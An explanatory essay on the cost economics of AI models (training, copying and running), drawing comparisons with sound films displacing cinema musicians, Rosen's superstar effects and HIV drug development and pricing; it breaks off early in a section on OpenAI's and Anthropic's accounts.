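# Training cost, copying cost and the economics of running one AI model as millions of workers

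## What training costs, what a copy costs, and why the difference matters

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind ChatGPT and Claude, is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set these weights by training the model, which means passing enormous amounts of text through it on specialised chips and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the output improves. Training takes thousands of chips and a great deal of money, but it produces a file that the owner can copy as easily as any other, and many computers can run the copies at once. Companies already use such models to write software, answer customers and review contracts, so a single trained model can do the work of many employees.

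The cost of an AI model's work has three separate parts: training the model, copying its file and running each copy. Writers often treat the last two as one. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) says in *AI and the Economy* that a company can often deploy a trained model "across millions of users at minimal additional cost". That is true of copying the file, but it greatly understates the cost of running the copies, because each one needs expensive chips for as long as it works.

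### Training, copying and running

Training gives a model the ability to do the work. *The Life of a Token* (2026) illustrates the scale with a hypothetical chip that processes 10,000 tokens a second. A token is the unit of text a model reads or writes, about three-quarters of an English word. Training on a trillion tokens would take that chip 100 million seconds, or more than three years. Developers therefore spread the job over many chips, usually tens of thousands for the most advanced models, according to the research group Epoch AI.

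The final training run is only a small part of the cost of developing a model. Developers first pay for experiments at various sizes, for synthetic data (training material that other models write) and for models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final runs took 9.6% of what OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. The figures were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed their shares. The exact ratios are uncertain because they rest on assumed chip prices and guesses about how busy the chips were, but a full figure for training cost has to include the experiments and the failures.

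Copying the file only lets the model run in a second place. The file's size is the number of weights times the bytes each one takes up, so 100 billion weights at two bytes each take up 200 gigabytes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with 1.6 trillion weights in a more compressed format, takes up 805 gigabytes. A connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer that in about eleven minutes.

Copying is far faster inside a data centre. In *FlashBoot*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) loaded DeepSeek-V4-Pro on one server and copied it to eight more in about 0.32 seconds. When eight servers all read from the first one, they shared its outgoing link, and each received about 104 gigabytes a second, compared with 825 for a single reader. The team therefore arranged the servers in a chain, with each passing data on while still receiving it, so that the total time hardly grows with the number of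 copies. This method needs a rack of chips with unusually fast links between them. On more ordinary equipment, LMSYS's *Updating 1T parameters in seconds* (2026) reports that sending new weights to a running trillion-parameter model took 7.2 seconds, down from 53. The economics are the same whether copying takes a third of a second or eleven minutes.

A copy produces work only while it is running, and running it adds a further expense. Each copy in Zhu and colleagues' experiment filled four graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing) with about 217 gigabytes apiece, and it occupies those chips for as long as it runs. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chips must reread the active weights and the stored context of the conversation from memory, as *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) explains.

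Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, meaning that anyone may download and run it, but running it takes far more hardware than copying it. It has 2.8 trillion weights, of which only 104 billion are used to produce any one token, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* model card. The next token may use different ones, so all of them have to stay loaded. In its launch announcement for *Kimi K3* (2026), the company recommends using 64 or more chips.

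Engineers disagree about which part of the hardware limits a running model. *Memory Scarcity* treats memory speed as the limit, while *Inference economics of language models* (2025) finds that at large scale, delays in passing data between chips matter more. In both accounts, a running copy occupies hardware. The 2025 paper also finds that even a small model of eight billion weights runs fastest on well over one chip.

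Rental prices turn this into money. In November 2026 the median advertised price for the newest group of GPUs was $5.45 an hour, according to Sarı, in *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. At that rate, the four chips under one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost about $22 an hour, or $191,000 for a year without a break. The third of a second that the copying takes costs a fifth of a cent. For the older H100 chip, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the price in actual deals, and 64 chips at $2.74 come to about $1.5 million a year, for a model whose weights cost nothing to download. (One running copy serves many users at the same time, so each of them pays for only a sliver of this.)

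Copying a model's file doesn't create the chips needed to run it, so the number of copies at work depends on how many chips their owner can get, and at what price. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* compares renting a cluster of GPUs to buying drugs. Sarı reports that the median price for the newest group of chips has risen from $2.12 in October 2024, though changes in the mix of listings may explain part of the increase.

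### The average cost of an hour of work

One formula holds the training cost and the running cost together:

AC = F/Q + m

F is the one-time cost of producing the model. Q is the number of hours the model works before a better one replaces it, and m is the marginal cost, the cost of running it for one more hour. AC is the average cost of an hour of work with all costs included. The formula leaves out the cost of copying the model because it is so small.

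Take invented numbers: a first cost of $1 billion and a running cost of $2 for each hour of work.

| Hours of work (Q) | Share of training cost per hour (F/Q) | Running cost per hour (m) | Average cost per hour (AC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | $1,000 | $2 | $1,002 |
| 10 million | $100 | $2 | $102 |
| 100 million | $10 | $2 | $12 |
| 1 billion | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| 10 billion | $0.10 | $2 | $2.10 |

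The same model is extremely expensive per hour of work at the top of the table and cheap at the bottom because its training cost is spread over more hours. Past a billion hours, adding more hours barely lowers the average cost, and only a lower running cost can reduce it much further.

Because of this, whether a job is worth automating depends partly on how many customers share the system. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) studies this for tasks that computer vision could take over, such as reading X-rays. For 420 tasks from 263 occupations, Li and colleagues asked 3,778 workers and other experts how accurate a system would have to be, then compared the cost of building and using one with the wages it would save. When each firm pays for its own system, automation makes sense for only about 11% of the pay that goes to these tasks. The share rises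 sharply when one system serves every firm with the same task. These results come from a cost model, not from observing firms, but the mechanism is the one in the table. Li and colleagues also find that F rises steeply with quality, so near-perfect accuracy can cost many times more than good accuracy, which may be fairly cheap.

The formula treats m as a fixed number, but m changes with the price of renting chips and the number of tokens each job uses. Newer models often use more tokens because they write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *The Headless Firm* (2026) adds the cost of mistakes. When a model signs contracts or files documents with a regulator, each action risks an expensive error, and the paper puts the expected liability for such work far above the price of the computing. Cheaper chips don't reduce that liability, which grows with every extra job.

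### Why people are different

Human workers also need a large investment before they produce anything, but each worker needs a separate one. Suppose schooling costs $200,000 and a career lasts 80,000 hours. The schooling then adds $2.50 to the cost of each hour, whether a country educates ten people or ten million. A million hours of work takes about a dozen careers and $2.5 million of schooling, far less than the $1 billion needed to train the model. A billion hours takes 12,500 careers and $2.5 billion of schooling, while the model's training still costs $1 billion. With these invented figures, the two costs are equal at 400 million hours. This is why, as Epoch AI points out, a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person.

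The economist Paul Romer supplied the vocabulary for this contrast. One person's use of a rival good, such as a sandwich or a parking space, keeps others from using it. Using a nonrival good, such as a recipe, leaves no less of it for anyone else. In *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990), Romer contrasted the design of a new product with the ability to add. Any number of factories can use the design at once, but the ability to add is tied to a person who can be in only one place at a time, and "training the second person to add is as costly as training the first."

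A trained model is partly nonrival and partly rival. Its skill is stored in a file, which is nonrival, but using that skill takes chips, which are rival. Books already allowed knowledge to be stored outside a person. Romer, in *Human Capital and Knowledge*, imagines someone who knows Pythagoras' theorem writing it down, after which many people can use the same text at the same time. Each of those readers still has to learn the theorem. A copy of a model starts with everything the original had learned, so training one model is like both writing the book and teaching all of its readers.

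Nonrival goods lead to increasing returns, meaning that doubling all the inputs more than doubles the output. Romer gives the example of a firm that spends 10,000 hours of engineering on a 20-megabyte disk drive, then makes 100,000 drives a year with one factory and 100 workers. Adding a second factory and another 100 workers doubles the output, and the firm need not pay for the design again. If the firm had also doubled the engineering to 20,000 hours and designed a 30-megabyte drive, the two factories would produce three times the original storage from twice the inputs. With AI, more chips can both train a better model and run more copies of it, though how much this would speed up a whole economy is harder to say.

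### Paying for the first copy

With increasing returns, whoever pays the first cost may struggle to recover it, because competition among many sellers of the same thing tends to push the price down to marginal cost. Romer observed that if disk drives sold at marginal cost, the revenue would cover the factory and the wages but leave nothing for the design. In the AI example, selling a billion hours at $2 each brings in $2 billion, which covers the cost of running the copies but not the $1 billion spent on training. To break even, the developer needs an average price of $3 an hour.

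The developer may have to accept less, because by then the training cost is sunk, meaning the money is spent whatever the developer does next. If it can get only $2.50 an hour, it still does better by selling, because a billion hours at that price recovers half of the training cost rather than none. Each sale makes sense, but the project still loses half a billion dollars. Investors who see this coming will not pay for the training.

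Chips can become a sunk cost too. *Memory Scarcity* separates the full cost of running a model, which includes paying off the hardware, from the marginal cost once the hardware is paid for. In a glut of chips, an owner of idle ones might sell the model's work for little more than the price of electricity. While chips are as scarce as they were in late 2026, the owner can rent them to somebody else instead, which keeps the price up.

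There are several well-known ways out, and each has a drawback.

- **Exclusive rights.** A patent or copyright lets the owner forbid copying for a time and charge more than marginal cost. Some buyers who would gladly have paid the marginal cost then go without.
- **Secrecy.** Many AI companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell only the output. Secrets leak, though, and rivals can learn from the output itself. Denain and Wu cite a disclosure by Anthropic, the developer of Claude, that MiniMax had drawn more than 13 million exchanges out of Claude to train on.
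- **Public funding.** Taxes can pay for the first cost, as they do for much basic science, and everyone can then use the result at marginal cost. A government has to choose what to fund, and it may choose badly.
- **Different prices for different buyers.** Suppose half of the billion hours go to customers who would pay $3.50 and half to customers who would pay no more than $2.50. At a single price of $3 the second group leaves, and the average cost for those who remain rises to $4, which is more than they will pay. If the seller charges each group what it is willing to pay, the revenue is $3 billion and exactly covers the cost. The seller has to be able to tell the groups apart and to stop one from reselling to the other.

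How much an imitator saves is unclear. A company that can see which ideas worked for the leaders should need fewer experiments and therefore use a larger share of its research computing for final training runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits that prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% does not. MiniMax's share also drops to about 12% without its Hailuo models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

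A company can charge more than marginal cost without overcharging. In Romer's model, firms do this and still make no profit over the life of a product, because new firms keep entering until the margin just covers the cost of the design. Moonshot AI has taken a greater risk with Kimi K3 by selling the model's output at $15 per million tokens while also publishing the weights. A company with enough chips can therefore run the model without paying for its training.

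Film studios and drug companies faced the problem of an expensive first copy long before AI companies did, so their history is useful evidence alongside AI's own short record. One question is who ends up paying for training. It could be customers, investors or taxpayers, and if nobody does, the next model may not get built. Another is how many copies can run at once, which depends on the supply of chips and on how much computing a day's work takes. A third is who gains when the average cost falls. It could be the developer, the firms that replace staff with copies, their customers or the sellers of chips, and the workers whose skills the model has learned may well lose. The last question is who checks the model before it spreads. A flaw in the weights is present in every copy from the start, whereas a badly trained employee does damage in one office, and a developer that has already spent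 a billion dollars loses revenue with each month it spends looking for flaws.

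## Sound films and the musicians they replaced

Until the late 1920s films were silent, so cinemas hired musicians to play during them. A small cinema might have a single organist and a large one a full orchestra. By 1928 cinemas employed about a quarter of all professional instrumentalists in the United States, at higher wages than other skilled workers earned, according to *A New Sound of Music*, H-Soz-Kult's review of James Kraft's history of the profession.

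Warner Bros. brought films with recorded sound to New York audiences in 1926, and *The Jazz Singer* followed in 1927. A studio could now pay an orchestra once, and any cinema with the right equipment could play the recording. TIME reported that about 2,000 American cinemas had that equipment by May 1929. A year later, according to the Auckland Star's *Talkie Victims* (1930), 400 musicians in the studios of New York and Hollywood were supplying music that played 17,000 to 20,000 times around the country.

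### The end of the cinema orchestra

Replacing musicians with sound equipment was an easy decision for a large cinema. *Musicians vs. the Talkies*, a history from Local 802 AFM, the New York branch of the musicians' union, puts the equipment at $9,000 to $15,000 and a 15-piece orchestra at close to $50,000 a year. At those prices the equipment paid for itself in two to four months. A small cinema with one organist on $75 a week would have needed more than two years to recover the cost.

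*The Birth of the Talkies* quotes a US Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that about 20,000 musicians worked in American cinemas in 1928 and that sound films displaced 9,885 of them within two years. In New York, the number of cinema musicians fell from 3,200 in 1928 to 1,500 in 1931. In a short history in *International Musician* (World Radio History), the union later claimed that 20,000 musicians lost their jobs in two years, but by the Bureau's estimate that would have been every cinema musician in the country.

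The Great Depression began while cinemas were switching to sound, so some of the jobs might have disappeared anyway. To separate the two causes, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (1931) studied Washington, D.C., which it thought the Depression had hurt less than any other city of its size. The number of permanent cinema musicians there fell from 193 to 72. In the cinemas for white audiences, the cuts all came in October 1930, when a new agreement between the union and the owners took effect. Every cinema in the city had switched to sound by then.

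Most of the surviving jobs were in just three cinemas, which still put on live variety acts and kept 61 of their 78 musicians. The five other large downtown cinemas kept only 8 organists out of 58 musicians, and the small neighbourhood ones kept nobody. The Bureau then traced 101 white musicians who had lost their places:

| Situation in 1931 | Musicians |
|---|---|
| Left Washington | 20 |
| Full-time work in music | 11 |
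| Part-time work in music | 19 |
| Work outside music | 21 |
| No work, supported by family | 13 |
| No work and no support | 9 |
| Unknown | 8 |

Radio created some new work. One Washington station paid local musicians $3,895 in 1929 and $35,331 in the first eight months of 1931. But the 81 musicians it used in April 1931 earned an average of $63 each over four weeks, less than most cinema musicians earned in one week. The Bureau couldn't tell whether these jobs went to unemployed musicians or to those who already had work.

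Sound also helped some workers, though not the ones it had displaced. A sound projector usually needed two licensed operators, whereas one man and a boy had been enough before. In Washington, 34 assistants who had earned about $15 a week became full operators earning at least $40 a week. Songwriters did well too. George and Ira Gershwin signed a $100,000 contract with Fox at the end of 1929.

The union, the American Federation of Musicians, fought back with strikes and then with advertising. In St. Louis in 1927, it won cinema musicians seven weeks of full pay without having to play. In 1930 it set up a Music Defense League, which spent more than $500,000 on newspaper advertisements asking the public to demand live music, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Musicians Wage War Against Evil Robots*. TIME's *Weber v. Robots* describes one advertisement, run in some 600 newspapers, in which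 a robot plucks a harp while a hound howls beside it. The public wasn't persuaded, and cinema attendance reached 90 million a week in 1930.

### A fee on every record

By the 1940s jukeboxes and radio stations were replacing live musicians with records. The union couldn't stop anyone from playing old records, so in 1942, under its new president James Petrillo, its members refused to make new ones.

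The companies had expected the ban and stockpiled recordings. They also tried to get around it by using musicians and studios in Cuba and Mexico, but failed, according to the Music Performance Trust Fund, which grew out of the dispute. Radio stations short of new records hired more live musicians.

In February 1943 the union offered to end the ban if the companies paid it a fixed royalty to distribute to unemployed musicians. Local 802 AFM's *The Silence Was Deafening* calls the idea novel because it asked employers to share responsibility for unemployment caused by new technology. The companies refused to pay into a fund that the union alone would control. Decca gave in that September, but RCA Victor held out until late 1944, when one of its managers said the only alternative was to abandon the record business. The royalty ranged from a quarter of a cent to five cents a record, according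 to Stereophile's *Recording Rules Orchestras*.

The Motion Picture Herald (1944) reported that the fund had received only $115,000 from other companies when RCA settled, and that Petrillo, who had just won the deal, predicted it would grow by $4 million a year. At a cent a record, that would have required sales of 400 million records a year.

The money paid musicians to give free public concerts. Little of it made up for the jobs lost in the cinemas more than a decade earlier. Local 802 AFM's *Another Take on James Petrillo* says most of it went to tens of thousands of musicians in small towns, the great majority of whom earned their living at something else. Many members in the big cities thought Petrillo was using the money to buy votes at union conventions. This is a New York view. The city was a centre of recording, so its musicians had given up a lot of work for a fund that mostly paid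 other people.

The Taft-Hartley Act, a 1947 law that restricted unions, made the original fund illegal. After a second recording ban, which lasted almost all of 1948, the companies agreed to pay into a replacement, the Music Performance Trust Fund, which still exists. According to Kraft, the original settlement was the first in which a union made employers pay into a fund for workers displaced by technology.

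### Why a small lead can be worth so much

Recording also changed who earned what among the musicians who still had work. The economist Sherwin Rosen explained in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) that when a performer can reach a bigger audience at little extra cost, a small difference in talent can produce a huge difference in income.

Suppose that 100 towns each have one singer and a 500-seat hall. Listeners will pay $11 to hear the best singer and $10 to hear any of the others. When everybody sings live, each singer fills one hall a night. The best singer brings in $5,500 and each of the others brings in $5,000, so a singer who is 10% better earns 10% more.

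Now suppose that all 100 singers can make recordings that sound as good as a live performance, and that playing one costs 50 cents a listener. The ordinary singers undercut one another until their recordings sell for 50 cents and earn them nothing. The best singer can charge almost a dollar more, because listeners value the performance a dollar more. At just under $1.50, the best singer's recording fills all 100 halls and makes about a dollar from each of 50,000 listeners, or $50,000 a night, which is nine times what the singer earned live. With 1,000 halls, the singer would make $500,000 without singing any better. Listeners also gain, because they hear the best singer for $1.50 instead of an ordinary one for $10.

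The example works only if reaching another listener is cheap and listeners can't make up for lower quality with quantity. If two ordinary songs were as enjoyable as one excellent song, ordinary singers could stay in business by offering two for the price of one.

Economists disagree about how much stardom depends on talent, as Adler says in *Stardom and Talent* (2005). Rosen thought that stars are more talented than their rivals, though by much less than their incomes suggest. But if people enjoy following the performers their friends follow, one of several equally good singers could become the star by luck.

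### What television did to entertainers

For decades nobody had tested Rosen's main prediction directly, because new technology usually spreads first to places that are already doing well. Koenig (2021), in *Technical Change and Superstar Effects*, avoided this problem by studying early American television. The first stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so each new station gave local entertainers a far larger audience than a theatre could. The government set the order in which places got stations, using fixed characteristics such as population.

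Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, musicians, dancers, athletes and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. The study compares changes in their pay in places where a station opened with changes elsewhere over the same years. Koenig could check this comparison because the Federal Communications Commission, which licensed the stations, froze new licences for four years from 1948 after discovering an error in its model of how far signals travel. Some places that were next in line therefore got no station, and the share of their entertainers with very high pay did not rise. In the places that did get a station, there was no increase in doctors, engineers or managers among the top 1% of earners.

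A new station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers who were among the top 1% of American earners, from about 4% to 8%. Between the 95th and 99th percentiles, the estimated gain was half as large and might have been zero. The number of entertainers fell at every level from the 25th to the 90th percentile and rose among the low-paid. An earlier version of Koenig's study reports that a station nearly quadrupled top entertainers' audiences and raised the top percentile's share of income by half.

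Entertainers also lost jobs, including in places that could receive television but had no station of their own. Their employment fell by about 13% where a signal was available. This estimate is much less certain than the one for top earners, and the true loss could be from about 1% to more than 20%.

Roughly 60% of television stars in 1950 had already been in the top tenth of earners in 1940, before television arrived. Their success didn't always last. After videotape arrived in 1956, stations could show programmes recorded elsewhere. By 1970, the places with early stations no longer had an unusually large number of highly paid entertainers. Korla Pandit, an organist who had been a local favourite on a Los Angeles station, failed to become a national star and reportedly went back to teaching piano.

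### How far AI models resemble recordings

Sound films resemble AI models most closely in their costs. A studio paid for the orchestra once and spread that cost over thousands of showings, as a developer does with training. The Washington figures also suggest that job losses can lag well behind the technology. The first cinema there installed sound in December 1927, but the white cinemas' musicians kept their jobs until the new agreement nearly three years later.

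Unlike a recording, which repeats one performance, a model does new work each time. A soundtrack could replace a cinema orchestra because every audience for a film could hear the same music. It couldn't follow a juggler whose timing changed from night to night or correct a pupil's fingering, so some displaced musicians found work teaching. A model can respond to each situation, which leaves workers fewer jobs of this kind to move into, at least among the tasks that models do well.

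Showing a film again also cost a cinema very little, whereas each new task adds to a model's running cost. This affects how a fee like Petrillo's would work. Record companies paid on each record, but a fee on each copy of a model's file would make little sense, because one file can serve a single user or a million. A fee on tokens would rise with the amount of work done, but it would also raise the running cost, which would deter some customers.

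Rosen's argument applies only partly to AI. Koenig expects superstars only where one person's work is a poor substitute for another's. Koenig told the American Economic Association that this is true of entertainment, because hearing two mediocre comedians is far less rewarding than one good show. But a company that needs invoices sorted has little reason to pay extra for the best model if a cheaper one does the job. The best model is more likely to take most of the market in work such as finding a serious security flaw, where several weak attempts may all fail.

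Even then, a better model may cost more to run. In the singer example, the best recording earned a dollar a listener because it cost no more to play than the others. If it had cost $1.50 a listener to play while the others cost 50 cents, the best singer would have earned nothing from it. And when a model wins, the money goes first to the company that owns the weights, not to the people whose work it was trained on.

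## HIV medicines: high development cost, low production cost

A new medicine, like a film soundtrack, costs a lot to create but little to reproduce. Unlike a studio, which could send out a film as soon as it was finished, a drug company has to wait for a regulator to approve its product. The history of HIV drugs illustrates both the pricing and the wait for approval.

### From $10,000 a year to $350

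By 1996 doctors knew that a combination of drugs could turn HIV infection from a fatal disease into a manageable one, but few of the people who needed the drugs could get them. *Driving a decade of change* ('t Hoen, Berger and colleagues, 2011) reports a price of $10,000 to $15,000 per patient per year in 2000. Only about one in a thousand Africans with HIV had access to treatment.

In February 2001 Cipla, an Indian maker of generic drugs (copies of another company's medicine), offered a three-drug treatment to the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) for $350 a year. Governments would pay $600, according to MSF's *AIDS Triple Therapy for Less than $1 a Day* (2001). The same combination cost about $10,400 in the United States.

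Competition soon brought down other prices too. By August 2001 another Indian firm, Ranbaxy, was asking less than $300, and the lowest brand-name price had fallen to $712, according to *Accessing ARVs* (Perez-Casas, Mace and colleagues, 2001). The paper's price list also suggests that one generic competitor isn't enough to lower prices much. Three of the drugs had only one generic maker, and its price was either higher than the patent holder's or only slightly lower. Hetero, for example, asked $3,504 a year for ritonavir, which the patent holder, Abbott, offered to poor countries for $650.

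Cipla could copy the drugs legally because India didn't grant patents on medicines themselves until 2005, when World Trade Organization (WTO) rules required it to. Indian firms could also combine three drugs in one pill, which was much harder to arrange in rich countries because three different companies controlled the patents on those drugs.

The countries that wanted to import generics often had patent laws of their own. In 1998, 41 drug companies and their trade association sued South Africa over a law meant to make cheap medicines easier to obtain. They dropped the case in April 2001 after a public outcry. That November, the WTO's members adopted the Doha Declaration, which affirmed that countries could interpret the patent rules to protect public health. For example, the rules allow a government to issue a compulsory licence, which lets another firm make a patented product and pay the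 owner a fee.

Most patients could not afford even $350, so the Global Fund, an international body that finances treatment, and PEPFAR, the American government's AIDS programme, began to buy HIV drugs in bulk. Generics rose from 15% of PEPFAR's purchases in 2005 to 89% in 2008, which saved it an estimated $323 million over the four years. By 2008, according to *A lifeline to treatment*, 96 of 100 countries reported buying HIV drugs from Indian generic makers. More than five million people in developing countries were on treatment by about 2010.

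### What a new drug costs to develop

The Indian firms could charge so little partly because they hadn't paid to discover the drugs or run the original trials. Estimates of that cost differ widely. DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen (2016), in *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry*, found that companies spent an average of $1.4 billion per approved drug. The figure rises to $2.56 billion with the cost of capital, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited.

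In 2020, Olivier Wouters of the London School of Economics (LSE) and others estimated about half as much. As first published, their average was $1.3 billion and their median $985 million, according to LSE's *average cost of developing a new drug*. Both studies include the cost of failed drugs and a 10.5% annual cost of capital, so neither factor explains the gap.

Much of the difference between the DiMasi and Wouters estimates probably comes from the choice of companies. DiMasi and colleagues surveyed 10 firms about 106 drugs, and the answers were confidential, so outsiders can't check them. Wouters used public accounts, but only 63 of the 355 drugs approved from 2009 to 2018 had usable figures. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* points out that those 63 came mostly from small and medium-sized companies, and large companies may run more expensive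 trials. *R&D Costs of New Medicines* notes that the public sample also contains too many drugs for rare diseases. In addition, DiMasi and colleagues assumed a higher failure rate than Wouters did, which adds to the cost of each success.

Two later studies help to explain the range. *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US* (Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a successful drug costs $173 million on average, which rises to $516 million with failures included and $879 million with the cost of capital added. *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development* (Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues, 2025) estimates an average of $1.31 billion for 38 drugs approved in 2019, but excluding two of them lowers the average to $950 million.

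| Study | Evidence | Median | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiMasi and colleagues | Confidential survey, 106 drugs | – | $2.56 billion |
| Wouters's 2020 study | Public accounts, 63 drugs | $985 million | $1.3 billion |
| Sertkaya and colleagues | Public and private data | – | $879 million |
| Mulcahy and colleagues | Company spending and trial records, 38 drugs | $708 million | $1.31 billion |

(All four include failures and the cost of capital, in the prices of different years.)

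The successful drug accounts for about a third of development spending in Sertkaya and colleagues' figures, excluding the cost of capital. The final training run of an AI model also accounts for only a minority of development spending.

A high development cost doesn't by itself explain a high price. Wouters, Berenbrok and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Research and Development Investments With Treatment Costs for New Drugs*, compared 60 drugs and found no link between what each cost to develop and what its maker charged. This is what one would expect, because the development money is already spent when the company sets the price, so it charges whatever buyers will pay. Expected prices still affect whether a company starts the next project, though perhaps only slightly. Mulcahy and colleagues cite an official American forecast that lower prices for Medicare, the public insurance scheme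 for older people, would reduce the number of new drugs by 1% over 30 years.

### Lenacapavir's two prices

Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead Sciences, prevents HIV infection with two injections a year and is nearly 100% effective. It launched in the United States at $28,218 a year. *Generic Lenacapavir HIV Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis could be Produced for $25 Per Person* (Fairhead, Fortunak and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a generic maker would have to charge $35 to $46 a year if two million people used it and $25 if five million did. The estimate covers raw materials, manufacturing, tax and a 30% profit. By the paper's figures, each person needs about two grams of the active ingredient a year, which costs $13 to $18 to make.

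In October 2024 Gilead gave six manufacturers royalty-free licences to sell generic versions of lenacapavir in 120 poorer countries with high rates of HIV, as Cullinan reports in *FDA Approves First Generic Of HIV Prevention Drug, Lenacapavir* (2026). One of them, Dr. Reddy's of India, committed early to a price in return for financial and technical help from Unitaid, a global health agency, and its partners. The Dr. Reddy's version should cost $40 a year, about one seven-hundredth of the American price.

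The large price difference lets Gilead recover its development cost without shutting out poor countries. At lenacapavir's list price, a drug that cost $1.31 billion to develop would earn that back once about 46,500 people had used it for a year, though discounts would raise that number. At $40 it would earn back almost nothing, however many people used it, because $40 is roughly what the drug costs to produce. The licences keep the cheap version out of the expensive markets by restricting where it can be sold. People outside the 120 countries can't buy it under those licences, even if they can't afford Gilead's price.

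Supply was still well short of demand in late 2026. Fairhead and colleagues put potential demand at 54 million people a year, whereas Gilead originally planned to supply about two million until generics arrived, a target it has since raised by half. More than 125,000 people in ten African countries had started on Gilead's version, which it supplies to poorer countries without profit. South Africa's programme pays a subsidised $60 a year for it, according to *Optimising scale-up of injectable lenacapavir for HIV pre-exposure prophylaxis in South Africa*. The first generic doses reached Zambia in November. In *First Deliveries of Generic Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention Arrive in Countries* (2026), the Global Fund expected deliveries to Uganda within days and to Zimbabwe in early 2027.

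A shortage of starter tablets could delay the use of generic lenacapavir. Everyone who starts on the drug must take four tablets over the first two days, and no generic tablets are on sale. One licensed manufacturer doesn't plan to make any, and another is months away from applying for approval, according to *Lenacapavir* (2026), a warning from the campaign group Make Medicines Affordable. The reason is again the average-cost formula. Users need injections every six months but tablets only at the start, so a manufacturer would have to spread the cost of developing the tablets and getting them approved over very few sales.

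### Checking before copying

A medicine is checked after most of its development cost has been incurred and before it is copied. A company tests a drug in the laboratory and then in trials on people, and can sell it at scale only if a regulator accepts the results. Fewer than 10% of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval, according to *Rethinking pharmaceutical development*. Each generic maker then has to show that its version matches the original and apply to national regulators. Checks on generics were less consistent in 2001, when Perez-Casas and colleagues warned that the suppliers on their list had not necessarily passed any international quality review.

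This takes time, and some people become ill while they wait. In lenacapavir's trials, treating about 42 people for a year prevented one infection. If two million people at similar risk wait a year for it and use nothing else, about 48,000 of them will become infected. Critics of slow approval add that regulators have a reason to be too cautious. When an approved drug harms people, the victims are known and the regulator takes the blame, but nobody can name the people a faster decision would have saved.

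The case for waiting is that nobody knew how well lenacapavir worked until the trials were over. If companies could have sold every drug that entered trials, patients would have had to choose among ten or more with little evidence of which one was good, and most of those drugs would never have won approval. Companies would also have had less reason to pay for trials, and patients less reason to join one and risk getting a placebo. Some drugs are also harmful. Thalidomide, a sedative that companies sold in dozens of countries from 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies. The United States largely avoided this because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe.

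The failure rate overstates how much harm the checks prevent, because many drugs fail for doing too little good and companies drop others for commercial reasons. Still, the 48,000 infections are the harm from waiting for a drug that turned out to be excellent, and a fair count would also have to include drugs that turned out less well.

Lenacapavir also suggests that much of the delay can be avoided without selling anything unchecked. The researchers ended the blinded part of both main trials early because the results were so strong. According to Gilead's account in *Lenacapavir for HIV Prevention*, the company paid for production capacity at its own risk so that doses for poorer countries would be ready sooner. The FDA gave the Dr. Reddy's version a priority review, according to allAfrica's *Generic HIV Prevention Injection Moves Closer to 120 Countries After FDA Approval* (2026), and tentatively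 approved it 16 months after the original. The head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, which supported the project, contrasted this with a ten-year wait. Gilead is preparing even earlier for a once-yearly version. Gilead (2026) announced that it had extended the six licences to cover that version, although the trial is still running and no regulator has approved it. If the trial fails, some of the preparation will have been wasted, but no patient outside the trial will have received that version.

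### How AI models differ

No American law requires an AI company to get a regulator's approval before it sells a model, although legislators have proposed such rules. Copying the medical system directly would be difficult because AI companies update their models constantly and often replace them within months. The lenacapavir that patients receive today is the same molecule that the trials tested, but a check of an AI model that took as long as a drug trial might finish after the model had gone out of use. Checking models should be easier in one respect, because copies of a model's file are identical. Each maker of a generic drug has to prove that its own product matches the original, while a test of one copy of a model applies to all of them, as long as they run in the same way.

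Most leading models are also sold as a service, which gives their developers more control after release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for problems and withdraw the model within hours. A lenacapavir injection stays in the body for six months, and doctors can't remove it. Waiting before release is therefore less important for a model than for a drug, provided that the developer notices the problem in time and the harm is reversible. Developers don't have this control over open-weight models, which nobody can recall once people have downloaded them.

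To prevent copying, drug companies rely mainly on patents, while AI companies mostly keep their weights secret. A patent makes the invention public and normally expires after 20 years, when anyone may copy it, but a secret has no expiry date. A government that thinks a drug costs too much can also issue a compulsory licence to a generic maker. That would achieve little for a secret model unless the government could also make the developer hand over the weights. Without them, a rival can only train its own model, which may have quite different faults and need checking from the beginning.

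## Whether a model earns back its training cost: the accounts of OpenAI and Anthropic

An AI developer often has only months to earn back what it spent on training a model. It can copy the model as often as it likes, but many customers leave as soon as a better one comes out. A drug company has much longer to recover its development costs, because it can sell a new medicine under patent for years after approval. Outsiders could only guess whether AI models earned back their training cost until 2026, when researchers pieced together OpenAI's finances from press reports and Anthropic published its accounts to sell shares.

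### Two ways to keep the books

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more on computing alone than they took in. Yet their chief executives, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, have argued that each model pays for itself. Both can be true because the companies report their results by year, while Altman and Amodei count revenue and costs by model.

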